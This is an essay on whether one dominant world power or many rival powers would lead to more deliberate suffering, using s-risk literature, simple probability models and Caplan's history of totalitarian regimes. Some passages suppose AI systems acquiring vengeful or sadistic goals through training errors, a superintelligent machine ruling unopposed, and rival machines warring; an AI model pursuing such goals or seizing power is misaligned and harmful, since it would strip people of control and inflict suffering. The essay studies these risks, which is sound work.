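# Would one dominant power or many rival powers lead to more deliberate suffering?

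## What deliberate suffering, a single power and many powers mean

One argument about whether the far future would be safer under one dominant power or many rival powers compares how widely the possible outcomes vary. If one ruler, human or artificial, controls everything, the world turns out as good or as bad as that ruler's values, because nobody else's values offset them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) described this risk in *What is a Singleton?*: "All the eggs are in one basket." If many powers share the world, some will probably be decent and some vicious, so the overall outcome should be less extreme.

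Suffering inflicted on purpose is a good test of the argument because it depends directly on the ruler's values. Unlike a famine, which can happen under a well-meaning government, a system of torture requires someone who wants it or is at least willing to order it.

### Suffering risks

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of far more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. Authors set the threshold differently. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today, which excludes even present factory farming. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) requires the suffering to be significant compared with all the future suffering that people should expect and could still influence.

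Such amounts would probably require settling space, which could enormously increase the number of living beings, or creating large numbers of digital minds. DiGiovanni notes in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that philosophers dispute whether digital minds could suffer.

An s-risk differs from a risk of extinction and can occur even in a future that is mostly happy. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Only about one being in ten billion is unhappy, yet the event is an s-risk because the absolute number of victims is so large. A cruel power that controlled a small part of an enormous and otherwise pleasant world could still bring about an s-risk, so an outcome "near the middle" does not rule one out.

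In *Review of the book*, a 2023 assessment of Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst*, Rozas argues that the threshold for an s-risk is hard to locate and too restrictive, since it excludes the rise of industrial animal farming. Rozas also objects to counting total suffering. If people filled the universe with wonderful lives that each included a few minutes of very mild discomfort, the total discomfort would be astronomical, and the definition would count this near-paradise as a grave s-risk. This objection has less force against deliberate suffering, because the person inflicting it usually means it to be intense. The vague threshold also matters little when comparing one power with many, since we only need to judge which arrangement would lead to more suffering.

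Small probabilities pose a harder problem. Rozas reports that Baumann puts the chance of an s-risk at no less than one in a thousand and multiplies it by the size of the catastrophe to show how much is at stake. By this reasoning, a bad enough outcome can outweigh every other concern even if it is extremely unlikely. Rozas thinks most people will find that very hard to accept, but admits that nobody has a good alternative to this reasoning. Estimates of the worst deliberate suffering have the same problem, because they too rest on small probabilities that no one can measure.

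### Deliberate, incidental and natural suffering

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Incidental suffering arises as a by-product when someone pursues another goal and either does not care about the suffering or is unwilling to sacrifice enough to avoid it. Factory farming is the standard example, since keeping animals in miserable conditions is the cheapest way to produce meat. Natural suffering occurs without any powerful agent's involvement, as when wild animals starve, fall ill or are killed by predators. It would become an s-risk if such life were common on many planets. Deliberate suffering, which Baumann calls "agential", arises when an agent actively wants to cause harm. A dictator who tortures people for enjoyment is the clearest example.

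The borders between these kinds of suffering are not always sharp. If human settlers carried wildlife to other planets, Baumann would count the animals' suffering as incidental, because people would have spread it. DiGiovanni also treats slavery as mostly incidental, reasoning that slaveholders wanted labour and gave the slaves' interests no weight, but makes an exception for corporal punishment. Violent entertainment is harder to classify. Baumann counts it as incidental suffering if people in the future run simulations of suffering minds for amusement, and cites gladiator fights and public executions as precedents, but some of those spectators surely came for the pain itself.

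Baumann offers all such scenarios as informed guesses and says that together they might be only a small fraction of the real risks, with most still unimagined. The same caution applies to everything below. The categories help separate causes but are little help in judging how likely each one is.

### Three motives

Very few agents want suffering for its own sake. DiGiovanni writes that any given agent is unlikely to have the goal of deliberately creating suffering, but that most of the ways this could happen have precedents. Three motives account for most of these ways.

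Sadism is the simplest. Some people enjoy inflicting pain. Baumann hopes that they will stay rare and that social pressure and the law will restrain them, but these restraints fail if a sadist controls the law. There is some reason to fear this, because sadism tends to occur with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Psychologists call these four traits the Dark Tetrad. DiGiovanni infers that people who want others to suffer may be unusually good at manipulation and unusually keen on power. This inference is suggestive at best, because it uses correlations between personality traits to predict how rulers behave.

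The wish to punish is far more widespread. Many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a long study of political and religious extremism, includes a survey of 1,084 people. It counted those who gave all three of these answers: that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish the evil with extreme suffering forever; that evil people should suffer unbearable pain "forever", in reply to a separate question about duration; and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. Between 11 and 14% of respondents did so in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The national samples must have been small, and the answers had no consequences for respondents, so the figures are poor evidence of what anyone would do with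 real power. But they suggest that the wish for unlimited punishment extends well beyond a handful of disturbed individuals.

Baumann lists hatred of an enemy group separately, but it often works through the wish to punish. People who hate a religion, class or ethnic group come to see its members as guilty, and so think more people deserve to suffer.

Someone who makes a threat, by contrast, may want only a concession and have no interest in suffering itself. If the other side refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, perhaps to keep later threats believable, the victims are no better off for the lack of malice. The Center on Long-Term Risk points to conflicts in which one side is compassionate and the other is not, since a threat to hurt third parties works only on someone who cares about them. The number of powers bears directly on this motive because extortion, unlike sadism,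 requires another party with something to give up.

The single power might be a machine, so some researchers ask whether a machine could acquire these motives. DiGiovanni suggests that training might favour vengeful behaviour, much as evolution did in humans, or that a system might learn it from human writing. Most goals that a badly trained system might end up with have nothing to do with suffering, but a system trained to care about suffering could come to seek it through a small error, known as a near miss. DiGiovanni cites a harmless precedent at OpenAI, where a bug made a language model maximise the outputs that people had rated poorly.

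### A single power

Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers would include preventing any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

A world parliament would not meet these conditions if its member states could defy it. Neither would a government of the whole Earth if independent space colonies lay within reach, because the colonies might one day challenge it. But two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart ever to affect each other.

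The definition does not restrict who holds the power or how. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. A singleton might also have no ruler. If every advanced culture came to share the same basic values, or if a single moral code spread everywhere because its followers rewarded one another and enforced it, Bostrom would count the result as one agency.

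A singleton can therefore be democratic and diverse. Bostrom compares it to a liberal state, where many people pursue unrelated goals under common rules and elected representatives make the decisions. A singleton run by a machine might only keep the peace, and do so discreetly enough that people would hardly notice it in daily life.

This breadth complicates the argument about extremes, which in its simple form assumes that one set of values governs the world with nothing to balance it. That assumption fits a dictator, and perhaps a machine with fixed goals. It fits a world republic much less well, because voters and representatives balance one another's values within the single power. The number of powers therefore does not determine how many people's wishes shape their decisions.

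Bostrom thinks life originating on Earth will more likely than not eventually form a singleton, in part because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. He also thinks surveillance and mind-control technology could make a singleton permanent. He considers singletons neither good nor bad in themselves. One could solve coordination problems that independent states cannot, but if it went bad, the whole of civilisation could go bad with it.

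### Many powers

A multipolar world has several independent powers, none of which can overrule the rest. Scholars of international relations often use the word more narrowly, for a world with several great powers of comparable weight, rather than two (bipolar) or one (unipolar). The Munich Security Conference, in its 2025 report, found it unclear whether the world is multipolar yet in this narrower sense. In the broad sense it clearly is, because even the strongest state of recent decades has had to live with others it could not command.

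All recorded history has been multipolar in this broad sense. The 2012 revision of *World Government* (2006), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, says that arguably no common political authority over all humankind has existed so far. The 2021 revision reports that some authors now see a world government as already present, or emerging, in global capitalism. Even if that view is right, global capitalism does not meet Bostrom's test, because no agency within it can put down every challenge to its own supremacy.

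Nobody has observed a singleton, so the evidence has to come from empires and states in which one person or party held nearly all the power. These are imperfect substitutes, because every one of them had neighbours who could invade it, shelter its refugees or outdo it, and a singleton would have no neighbours.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* observes that if a singleton emerges, the agents of the earlier multipolar world will have shaped it. The essay also holds that the lasting state that follows once every possible technology exists is what matters for s-risks. On that view, the two arrangements should be compared as long-term states, and the struggle that leads to either one matters mainly because of the state it produces.

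### Why intentions may come to matter more

Deliberate cruelty causes only a small part of the suffering in the world today. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* accepts that natural and accidental harms still dominate, but argues that this will change. It reasons that a civilisation at technological maturity, having developed more or less all possible technology, would have enormous control over its surroundings. Fewer things would happen to people by accident, and the wishes of the most powerful would decide a growing share of what happened. The paper cites the steep fall in deaths from infectious disease and starvation since 1800 as an early sign of this. DiGiovanni reports a similar expectation, that future people will be both willing and able to deal with familiar causes of suffering such as congenital disease and poverty.

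Wealth might strengthen the effect. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers people who are millions or billions of times richer than anyone now. Most personal wants are quickly satisfied, so most of such a fortune would go to whatever its owner never has enough of, which might be helping others but might equally be collecting galaxies, building shrines to themselves or meeting the demands of an ideology. Today's billionaires give away around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return, which Forethought takes as weak evidence that riches alone do not make people generous. The desire to punish the wicked without limit is another want that is never satisfied, and someone this rich could afford to act on it.

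The argument is weak where it claims that unintended harm will recede. Such harm has receded where it fell on people the powerful cared about, but technology has made it worse where they were indifferent. By DiGiovanni's figures, people killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat from 1970 onwards, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. Greater control over the world makes the values of the powerful matter more, but indifference is also a matter of values, and it may well cause more suffering than cruelty does.

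Forethought raises the possibility that evolutionary forces, rather than human choice, will determine the future, even if nearly everyone wants something else. That danger is greatest where independent powers compete and cannot risk falling behind. A singleton could end such competition, and would then meet very little resistance in carrying out its intentions, good or bad.

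## What dividing power does to the average and to the extremes

Suppose that N powers hold equal shares of the world, and each has the same probability p of being cruel, independently of the others. A cruel power fills its whole share with deliberate suffering, while the rest cause none. Total suffering has a maximum of 1, reached if every power is cruel.

Each of the N powers then adds 1/N to the total with probability p and otherwise adds nothing. On average each adds p/N, so expected total suffering is p however many powers there are. For example, expected suffering is 5% of the maximum whether there is one ruler with a 5% chance of being cruel or twenty rulers with a 5% chance each.

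The number of powers does change the spread of outcomes. Each power's contribution has a variance of p(1 − p)/N², and the variances of independent contributions add up, so the variance of the total is p(1 − p)/N. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures how far outcomes typically lie from the average. With p = 0.05, it is about 0.22 for one power and 0.05 for twenty. Each additional power reduces the spread by less than the one before. Going from one power to four halves the standard deviation, but cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred powers.

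Real powers are seldom equal, and when one is far larger than the rest, the variance is much closer to that of a single power than you would expect from the number of powers. With unequal shares, the variance is p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared shares. If one power holds half the world and ten others hold 5% each, that sum is 0.275 and the standard deviation is 0.11, roughly the same as with four equal powers.

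The economics paper *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) makes the same comparison for disasters. It sets N independent accidents that might each kill one person against a single accident, with the same probability, that would kill N. The expected number of deaths is equal, but the paper classes the single accident as more catastrophic, because anyone who minds each further death more than the last must prefer the separate accidents. This test is stricter than comparing variances, and a single power still counts as more catastrophic under it. The result depends on independence. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) proves that, for two people with fixed individual risks, more correlation always makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic.

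### Where catastrophe begins

Whether twenty powers are safer than one depends on how much cruelty we count as a catastrophe. With p = 0.05, the chances are as follows.

| Share of the world under cruel powers | One power | Twenty powers |
|---|---|---|
| Any at all | 5% | 64% |
| At least 10% | 5% | 26% |
| At least 15% | 5% | 7.5% |
| At least 20% | 5% | 1.6% |
| At least half | 5% | about one in a hundred million |

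The chance for one power is the same in every row because a single ruler's cruelty covers either the whole world or none of it. With twenty powers, at least one territory is more likely than not to be under cruel rule, but cruel rule almost never covers half the world. One power is less likely to put a small share of the world under cruel rule, and twenty are less likely to put a large share under it, with the crossover between 15% and 20%. Someone who fears cruel rule over most of the world should therefore prefer twenty powers, while someone who considers even one permanently cruel territory a catastrophe should prefer a single power.

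One power looks safer than many under the usual definition of an s-risk, because a single cruel territory in a large enough future would meet that definition. Dividing such a world among twenty powers increases the chance of an s-risk from 5% to 64% without changing expected suffering. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a possible future of this kind, in which rival powers persist indefinitely and fanatics permanently control a non-trivial fraction of the universe.

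This is a reason to be careful with thresholds. Baumann (2020) warns of proportion dominance, a bias that makes reducing suffering from 10 units to 0 seem more worthwhile than reducing it from 100 to 90, although the gain is the same. A threshold at "any cruel territory" has the same fault, since it counts one cruel territory as being as bad as twenty, whereas expected suffering includes the harm from every one. Division also doesn't change the odds for a person born at a random place in the world, who has a 5% chance of living under a cruel power either way.

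This section has so far assumed that more powers means smaller shares of the same world. The economist Paul Samuelson pointed out in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) that an insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles the most it can lose. The insurer reduces the risk to each owner by spreading the same ships over more owners. If rival powers raced to settle regions that a single power would have left empty, each new power would add territory, just as each new ship adds to the insurer's possible loss. Twenty powers with a world each would have an expected total of one world of suffering, and the standard deviation would rise from 0.22 to 0.97 of a world. The cruel fraction would still tend towards 5%, but the expected number of victims would be twenty times as large.

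The same arithmetic applies to very good outcomes. If each power has a 5% chance of building a superb society throughout its share, the expected amount is 5% of the best possible world, however many powers there are. A single power has a 5% chance of making the whole world superb. Twenty powers would almost never do so, though at least one of them would probably make its own territory superb. Someone willing to gamble for the best possible world therefore has a reason to favour a single power, while someone afraid of the worst has a reason to oppose it, because a single power makes both extremes more likely.

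Forethought discusses the view that even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a mostly great future, because under the right conditions the dictator would work out what makes a future valuable, come to care about it and largely succeed. If so, the chance of a good outcome would be high for a single power and for each of many, so the argument concerns how likely a ruler is to be good and has little bearing on the number of rulers. Forethought doubts that rulers are likely to agree on what is valuable, because people who reflect from different starting points may end up far apart, even if they make no factual mistakes and have superintelligent advisers.

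### Separate territories and joint decisions

When powers rule separate territories, a kind power keeps its own territory free of deliberate suffering, but its kindness doesn't help another power's victims. The total is the sum of the suffering in every territory. The rulers' values could moderate one another if the powers instead decided together on rules that bind everyone.

Suppose twenty members vote on whether to impose cruelty on the whole world, and at least eleven must vote in favor. If each member has an independent 5% chance of being cruel, a cruel majority arises less than once in a billion cases. Expected suffering is nearly a hundred million times lower than under a single ruler with the same 5% chance of being cruel. Deciding jointly therefore lowers the average, which dividing the world into territories cannot do in this model. It also prevents isolated cruel territories, provided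 the common rules actually apply everywhere.

The voting rule matters as much as the number of members. The chance of cruelty for everybody would be 64% if any one member could order it, and about one in 10²⁶ if all twenty had to agree. Majority voting also magnifies whatever most members are inclined to do. If each member had a 60% chance of being cruel, the majority would be cruel about 76% of the time, so people would be safer under one member chosen at random.

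These tiny probabilities are far too optimistic for any real assembly, because its members influence one another, often share an ideology and need institutions to make the vote count. Still, a world assembly that could enforce its decisions everywhere would be a singleton. The safest arrangement in the model is therefore a single power with many decision-makers, as long as most of them are likely to be decent.

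Well-disposed powers might also protect people without a common government, if there are enough of them. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explore this in a draft on the "polarity problem", their name for the question of whether one superintelligent machine or several will shape the future. They imagine that each new machine has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. A single machine would then give people a 10% chance of safety, while a large population of machines would have about 10% on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the large population is probably better, because people may need only a critical mass of allies and could also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

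Whether twenty machines are safer than one depends on how many allies people need among them. A single machine has a 10% chance of being an ally. Among twenty, the chance of at least two allies is 61%, of at least four 13% and of at least five only 4%. Twenty machines are therefore safer than one if four allies are enough, but more dangerous if it takes five. As the number of machines grows, the share of allies approaches 10%, so people are almost certainly safe if the share they need is below 10% and almost certainly unsafe if it is above.

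Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their preference for many machines tentative. Long, indecisive wars between machines could cause human casualties even if many of the machines were friendly, and they accept that a high enough risk of this could make it safer to gamble on a single machine. They count extreme suffering among the dangers relevant to the choice, but their argument mainly concerns whether people survive and keep some power, so it applies only partly to deliberate suffering. Friendly machines that controlled a tenth of the world might be able to defend humanity in their own territory but not to reach victims elsewhere.

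### When the average changes

Expected suffering stays at p only if a cruel power does harm in proportion to its share of the world. Suppose instead that a cruel power with share s causes sᵏ units of harm, so that a cruel ruler of the whole world still causes 1 unit. With N equal powers, each cruel one causes (1/N)ᵏ units, and the expected total is p × N¹⁻ᵏ.

If harm grows as the square of the share (k = 2), dividing the world among twenty powers cuts expected suffering from 0.05 to 0.0025. This could happen if the worst cruelty needed resources that only a very large power could gather, or if small powers had to use most of their resources for defence. If harm grows as the square root of the share (k = ½), the same division raises expected suffering from 0.05 to about 0.22. This would fit rulers whose cruelty has a limit, such as those who want to torment a fixed number of personal enemies.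 Each needs only a small part of the world, so dividing it gives more such people the means. Rulers who want to punish without limit are closer to the proportional case, because they can use any amount of territory.

Dividing power is most dangerous if any cruel power, however small, could ruin everything. Expected harm would then equal the chance that at least one cruel power exists, which is 64% for twenty powers. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models something similar with "destroyers", people who would wipe out the value of the whole future if they could. Its guess is that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer. If so, the danger keeps growing until about 100 million people share power. The best number of powerholders is about 10,000 in the version of the model that weighs this danger against the chance of including someone very good.

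Forethought puts the best number of powerholders at between 10,000 and a million, assuming that they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen living people do. It gives less weight to the danger from destroyers because it thinks others would probably see the danger and take precautions, making it unlikely that one person could ruin everything. It also suspects that the best number is higher, because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the bad character of many who seize it. All of these figures rest on guesses about how rare certain people are. The model also gives a ruined future a value of zero, the same as an empty one. A future of mass torture would be far worse than an empty one, and including it would lower the best number of powerholders.

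Trade between powers can also change the average. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, ask how close groups with very different moral views could come to an ideal future by compromising and trading. If trade lets a good minority achieve more than its share of power, dividing power raises the average amount of good achieved and makes it less variable. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of the future grew as the square root of the share of the world in good hands. Twenty powers, each with a 5% chance of being good, would then reach about 17% of the best possible value on average, compared with 5% for a single power with the same chance.

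In Forethought's model, most powerholders are "easygoers", who care about what happens fairly close to home and would bid little for distant galaxies at auction. The rare people who want those galaxies are "bodhisattvas", who would fill them with flourishing beings, and "rivals", who want the same resources for something incompatible. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, a single ruler chosen at random will almost certainly be neither, but a million powerholders would include about a hundred of each, and the two groups would divide distant space roughly equally.

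But an auction would give rare cruel values as much influence as rare good ones. Suppose the rivals wanted distant space so that they could punish heretics forever. With a million powerholders, they would get about half of it. A single ruler chosen at random would have had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of wanting to use it that way. Free trade among many powers would then raise expected suffering enormously, unless the easygoing majority refused to sell to such people. The case for dividing power and allowing trade therefore depends on some limit to what people may buy.

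### The break-even comparison

The basic model also assumes that a ruler is as likely to be cruel under one arrangement as under the other, that nobody escapes, and that powers never harm anyone to put pressure on each other. Relaxing these assumptions while keeping harm proportional to territory gives a simple comparison. Let p1 be the chance of cruelty under a single power, and pN the chance for each of many. Let r be the share of the harm under many powers that people avert by escaping, by intervening from outside or by overthrowing a cruel ruler earlier than they could overthrow a single power. Finally, let t be the expected harm from threats between rivals, measured like the rest as a share of the maximum. A single power leads to more expected suffering when

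p1 > pN × (1 − r) + t

If p1 and pN are both 0.05 and r is 0.4, cruel rulers in a divided world cause an expected 0.03, compared with 0.05 under a single power. If threats add 0.01, the divided world's total is 0.04 and a single power is worse. If threats add 0.03, the total is 0.06 and many powers are worse. The two arrangements are equally bad at t = 0.02, so a difference of two percentage points in t, which nobody has measured, is enough to change which one is worse.

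The chance of cruelty matters just as much. If the struggle for supreme power favoured ruthless people and p1 were 0.10, threats would have to add more than 0.07 for many powers to be worse than one. If safeguards reduced p1 to 0.01 while the chance for each independent ruler stayed at 0.05, many powers would be worse even without threats. In this calculation, the number of powers affects expected suffering only through p1, pN, r and t. Past tyrannies provide evidence about p1 and pN, the outcomes of refugees and foreign interventions about r, and research on extortion about t.

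### How much suffering lies in the worst cases

People who study s-risks disagree about how much expected suffering comes from a few extreme outcomes. If most of it does, any comparison of averages depends on very small probabilities. In the basic model, that share depends on the number of powers. The worst 5% of outcomes account for all the expected suffering under a single power, but only about 17% of it under twenty.

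Baumann's essay *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* proposes ways to make its title question precise. One is to ask whether the worst 1% of outcomes account for more than half of expected suffering. Another is to use the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every outcome contains the same amount of suffering and close to 1 if a few outcomes contain nearly all of it. Baumann suggests 0.75 as the threshold for saying that extreme outcomes dominate. For comparison, the coefficient for global income is between 0.61 and 0.68.

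There are some reasons to expect the worst outcomes to account for most expected suffering. Most futures probably contain very little suffering compared with the physical maximum, so the worst could be many orders of magnitude worse than the rest. The death tolls of wars also follow a distribution in which a few are enormous. But Baumann doubts that expected suffering in different states of the world spans more than about six orders of magnitude, and thinks it very unlikely that anyone will carry out threats on a vast scale. Present-day suffering also has no clearly dominant source. Factory farming is the usual candidate, but industrial fishing and insect farming may rival it. Baumann concludes that worst cases deserve a significant part of the available resources, but far from all.

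The essay suggests treating future suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as the degree of conflict and the distribution of values. Multiplying such factors produces a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the amount follows a bell curve. How concentrated the suffering is depends on sigma, the standard deviation of that logarithm, which nobody knows. With a sigma of 1, the Gini coefficient is 0.52 and the worst 1% of outcomes contain about 9% of expected suffering. With a sigma of 2, the coefficient is 0.84, but the worst 1% still contain only about 37%. Whether expected suffering counts as concentrated in the worst outcomes can therefore depend on the measure, even if everyone agrees on the distribution.

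The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* argues that even if a small fraction of outcomes dominates, that fraction need not consist of a few similar scenarios. In the United States in 2007, the richest 1% owned 35% of the wealth, but there were about three million of them and they had grown rich in many different ways. In a standard collection of American English texts, just 0.27% of the vocabulary makes up half of all the words used, but that is still 135 words, far more than "a few".

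Wealth and vocabulary are only analogies, so they give no evidence about the distribution of future suffering. But they do show that a long tail is not in itself an argument against a single power. It would be one only if the tail consisted mainly of outcomes that a single power makes more likely. A cruel world government would certainly be among the worst outcomes, but so might a war between rivals who carry out their threats, or a huge territory under cruel rule that nobody can invade.

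Baumann (2020) supports a focus on bad outcomes with a simpler picture of three futures: one without severe suffering, one with about as much as today, and one with suffering on an astronomical scale. Baumann argues that the gap between today's level and the astronomical one is so large that it probably matters more than the gap between today's level and none, even after allowing for the lower probability of astronomical suffering. Like Rozas, Baumann worries about letting remote possibilities decide everything, and partly for that reason again endorses only a moderate version of this view. The picture is of limited use in choosing between one power and many, because both arrangements could lead to astronomical suffering.

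### What aversion to risk adds

Someone who cares only about the expected amount of suffering has no reason to care about the spread. Rheinberger and Treich show that a utilitarian sum, which adds up everyone's welfare and weights it by probability, gives no weight to the spread. Anyone who prefers the narrower spread for its own sake has to hold that suffering gets worse more than proportionally as the total grows.

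Suppose a person judges outcomes by the square of total suffering. The expected score for a single power is still 0.05, as before, because the square of 1 is 1. For twenty powers it is about 0.005, so this person regards the single power as about ten times worse, although the expected amount of suffering is the same. The squaring reflects the person's attitude to the total, not an assumption that a large power causes more suffering per unit of territory. That assumption would change the facts and give even a risk-neutral person a reason to prefer division.

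Aversion to risk is easy to confuse with the real damage a larger disaster does. Rheinberger and Treich cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million lives with the certainty of losing 200. The expected loss is the same, but Sunstein would deal with the larger danger first, because losing two-thirds of the American population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. Much of that extra harm would presumably be real damage, such as the collapse of everything the survivors depended on. Similarly, if universal cruelty is worse because no outsiders remain to help the victims, that extra harm belongs in r and should not be counted again as aversion to risk.

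Most people do not seem to be averse to catastrophe in the technical sense of preferring deaths to be spread out rather than bunched together. More of the surveys that Rheinberger and Treich reviewed found a preference for bunching than for spreading. In one survey of 222 people, 67% thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents on the London Underground would be worse than the same number in a single accident, while 20% thought the single accident would be worse. Answers also change with the wording. In a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 78% preferred a gamble to a certain loss when the options described deaths, but 72% preferred the certain result when equivalent options described lives saved. These surveys don't show which attitude is right, and they are weak evidence about attitudes to anything as large as an s-risk, because most concerned fewer than a thousand hypothetical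 deaths.

Caring about equality can even favour the wider spread. Rheinberger and Treich recall an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four has to fly, and one of four aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they split up, yet they would do better to fly together, because then nobody is left to mourn. A cruel single power would give everyone the same fate, while a divided world would leave some people in torment as others prospered. Someone who cared only about equality of outcomes would therefore prefer the single power, though few people would think this a good enough reason to risk universal cruelty.

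*Should longtermists recommend hastening* defends caution differently, by reporting arguments that people may reasonably give the worst outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify, even if every unit of suffering is equally bad. This is incompatible with standard expected utility theory. On this view, a person could prefer divided power out of caution, but wouldn't have to.

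Either form of caution can reverse the break-even comparison. With p1 and pN at 0.05, r at 0.4 and t at 0.03, many powers lead to slightly more expected suffering than one, but a person who judges by the square of the total would still prefer many. If threats caused a steady harm of 3% of the maximum, the divided world would score about 0.004, against 0.05 for the single power. If threats instead had a 3% chance of ruining the whole world, the divided world would score about 0.03, which is still lower.

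## The case against a single power: capture by totalitarians with no rival left

The main argument against a single power is that if totalitarians took over its government, there would be no outsiders, so nobody could stop them and their cruelty might never end. In a divided world, people can sometimes escape a cruel ruler, and outsiders can intervene or at least outlast the regime.

Bostrom lists the safeguards that a bad singleton would lack. When one state among many stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, competitors may overtake it. Other states may invade or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Foreign technology and science may eventually reach it, and more successful societies may serve as models for reform or revolution.

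Some of these safeguards are weak against cruelty. Competition threatens poor and militarily weak states, so a cruel state that is rich and well armed has little to fear from it. Imported technology may help the secret police as much as the public. Invasion can end cruelty, but states seldom go to war mainly to rescue another country's victims. A dictator can ignore the example of better societies, but in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that this example was probably the main reason new leaders of totalitarian regimes so often softened them.

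### How totalitarian regimes ended

By Caplan's count, totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. Its main purpose was to remake people so that they would serve their rulers instead of themselves. Since few people want to change that much, the rulers threatened harsh punishment and made the threats credible by carrying them out on a massive scale. Some victims could not have complied, because they were punished for their parents' class. The suffering these punishments caused was deliberate, but the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, which killed 30 million people, was at least partly a by-product of economic policy.

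The main totalitarian regimes did not last long, but Caplan thinks this was mostly luck rather than something inherent in them. Nazi Germany fell after less than thirteen years because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals favoured a less aggressive foreign policy, so he could probably have ruled for life, as Stalin and Mao did, if he had attacked fewer countries.

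Succession undid their systems. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let agriculture become private in practice and moved China towards a market economy. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 after a reformer, Mikhail Gorbachev, had reached the top. Caplan thinks the Politburo could have prevented this by considering only hard-liners. He argues that these regimes changed course because their new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because their economies no longer worked. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good.

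Caplan traces this unwillingness to the existence of freer countries. Senior officials were especially likely to see the outside world for themselves and could tell that people there were richer and happier. A regime can shut itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, and this may keep its future leaders loyal for a few generations. But without foreign ideas it falls behind, until its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian state with freer rivals must therefore either expose its future leaders to the outside world or become too weak to survive.

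A totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its leaders would have no better society to compare with their own. Stagnation might even help it last, because officials can follow a rule against all change more easily than a rule against dangerous changes.

The historical evidence for this argument is thin. Caplan grants that the Soviet bloc regimes fell together and count as roughly one observation. The overview *Stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the typical causes of collapse. Of these, only foreign war would disappear entirely under a single power. The successors who softened totalitarian regimes may also have had motives that would persist in a world state. Stalin's lieutenants had lived in fear of him and Deng had been purged by Mao, so they had personal reasons to want a less murderous system, whatever they thought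 of the West.

New technology might solve the problem of succession. Bostrom counts better surveillance among the technologies that could make a singleton permanent. Caplan expects surveillance to add little, because the later Soviet leaders kept a whole nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He thinks secret sceptics who rise through the party are a greater danger to such a regime. Brain scans or genetic tests might identify them, and a drug that stopped ageing would let a dictator do without a successor. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine had kept them in good health.

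The same technologies could make totalitarian rule less violent. Caplan points to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where the rulers hardly need terror because their subjects want to obey. Such a regime could last forever and cause relatively little deliberate suffering, so permanence alone does not produce the worst outcomes. Rulers would have less reason to terrorize docile subjects into obedience, but some might still hurt them to punish heresy or because they enjoyed inflicting pain.

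Caplan's argument also applies to some divided worlds. In George Orwell's *1984*, three totalitarian powers control the Earth. Their leaders see only misery abroad, and each power needs only to keep up with two other stagnant societies. The protection therefore comes from freer rivals, and having several tyrannies instead of one does not help people much. Still, having more countries makes it more likely that at least one is free. If each country had an independent 90% chance of being totalitarian, the chance that all were totalitarian would be 73% in a world of three countries, but only 12% in a world of twenty.

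### Caplan's estimates

Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for 1,000 years or more. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if it drops to one. Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality would lower his estimate to 3% if parents were free to use it, or raise it to 10% if governments regulated it extensively. He offers these figures to clarify disagreements and does not claim that anyone has definitive numbers.

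Much of the gap between 0.1% and 25% follows from the definition, because a totalitarian world government can hardly exist while the number of countries stays the same. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that uniting the world is extremely dangerous. The 0.1% also leaves out the tyranny that a divided world could contain, such as permanent regimes in a third of its countries, or the three powers in Orwell's *1984*.

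The 25% figure is more informative. Because Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically, that figure is in effect his estimate of how often one would decay into lasting tyranny. The two figures also imply that he gives a world government roughly a one-in-five chance of forming, since 25% of 20% is 5%.

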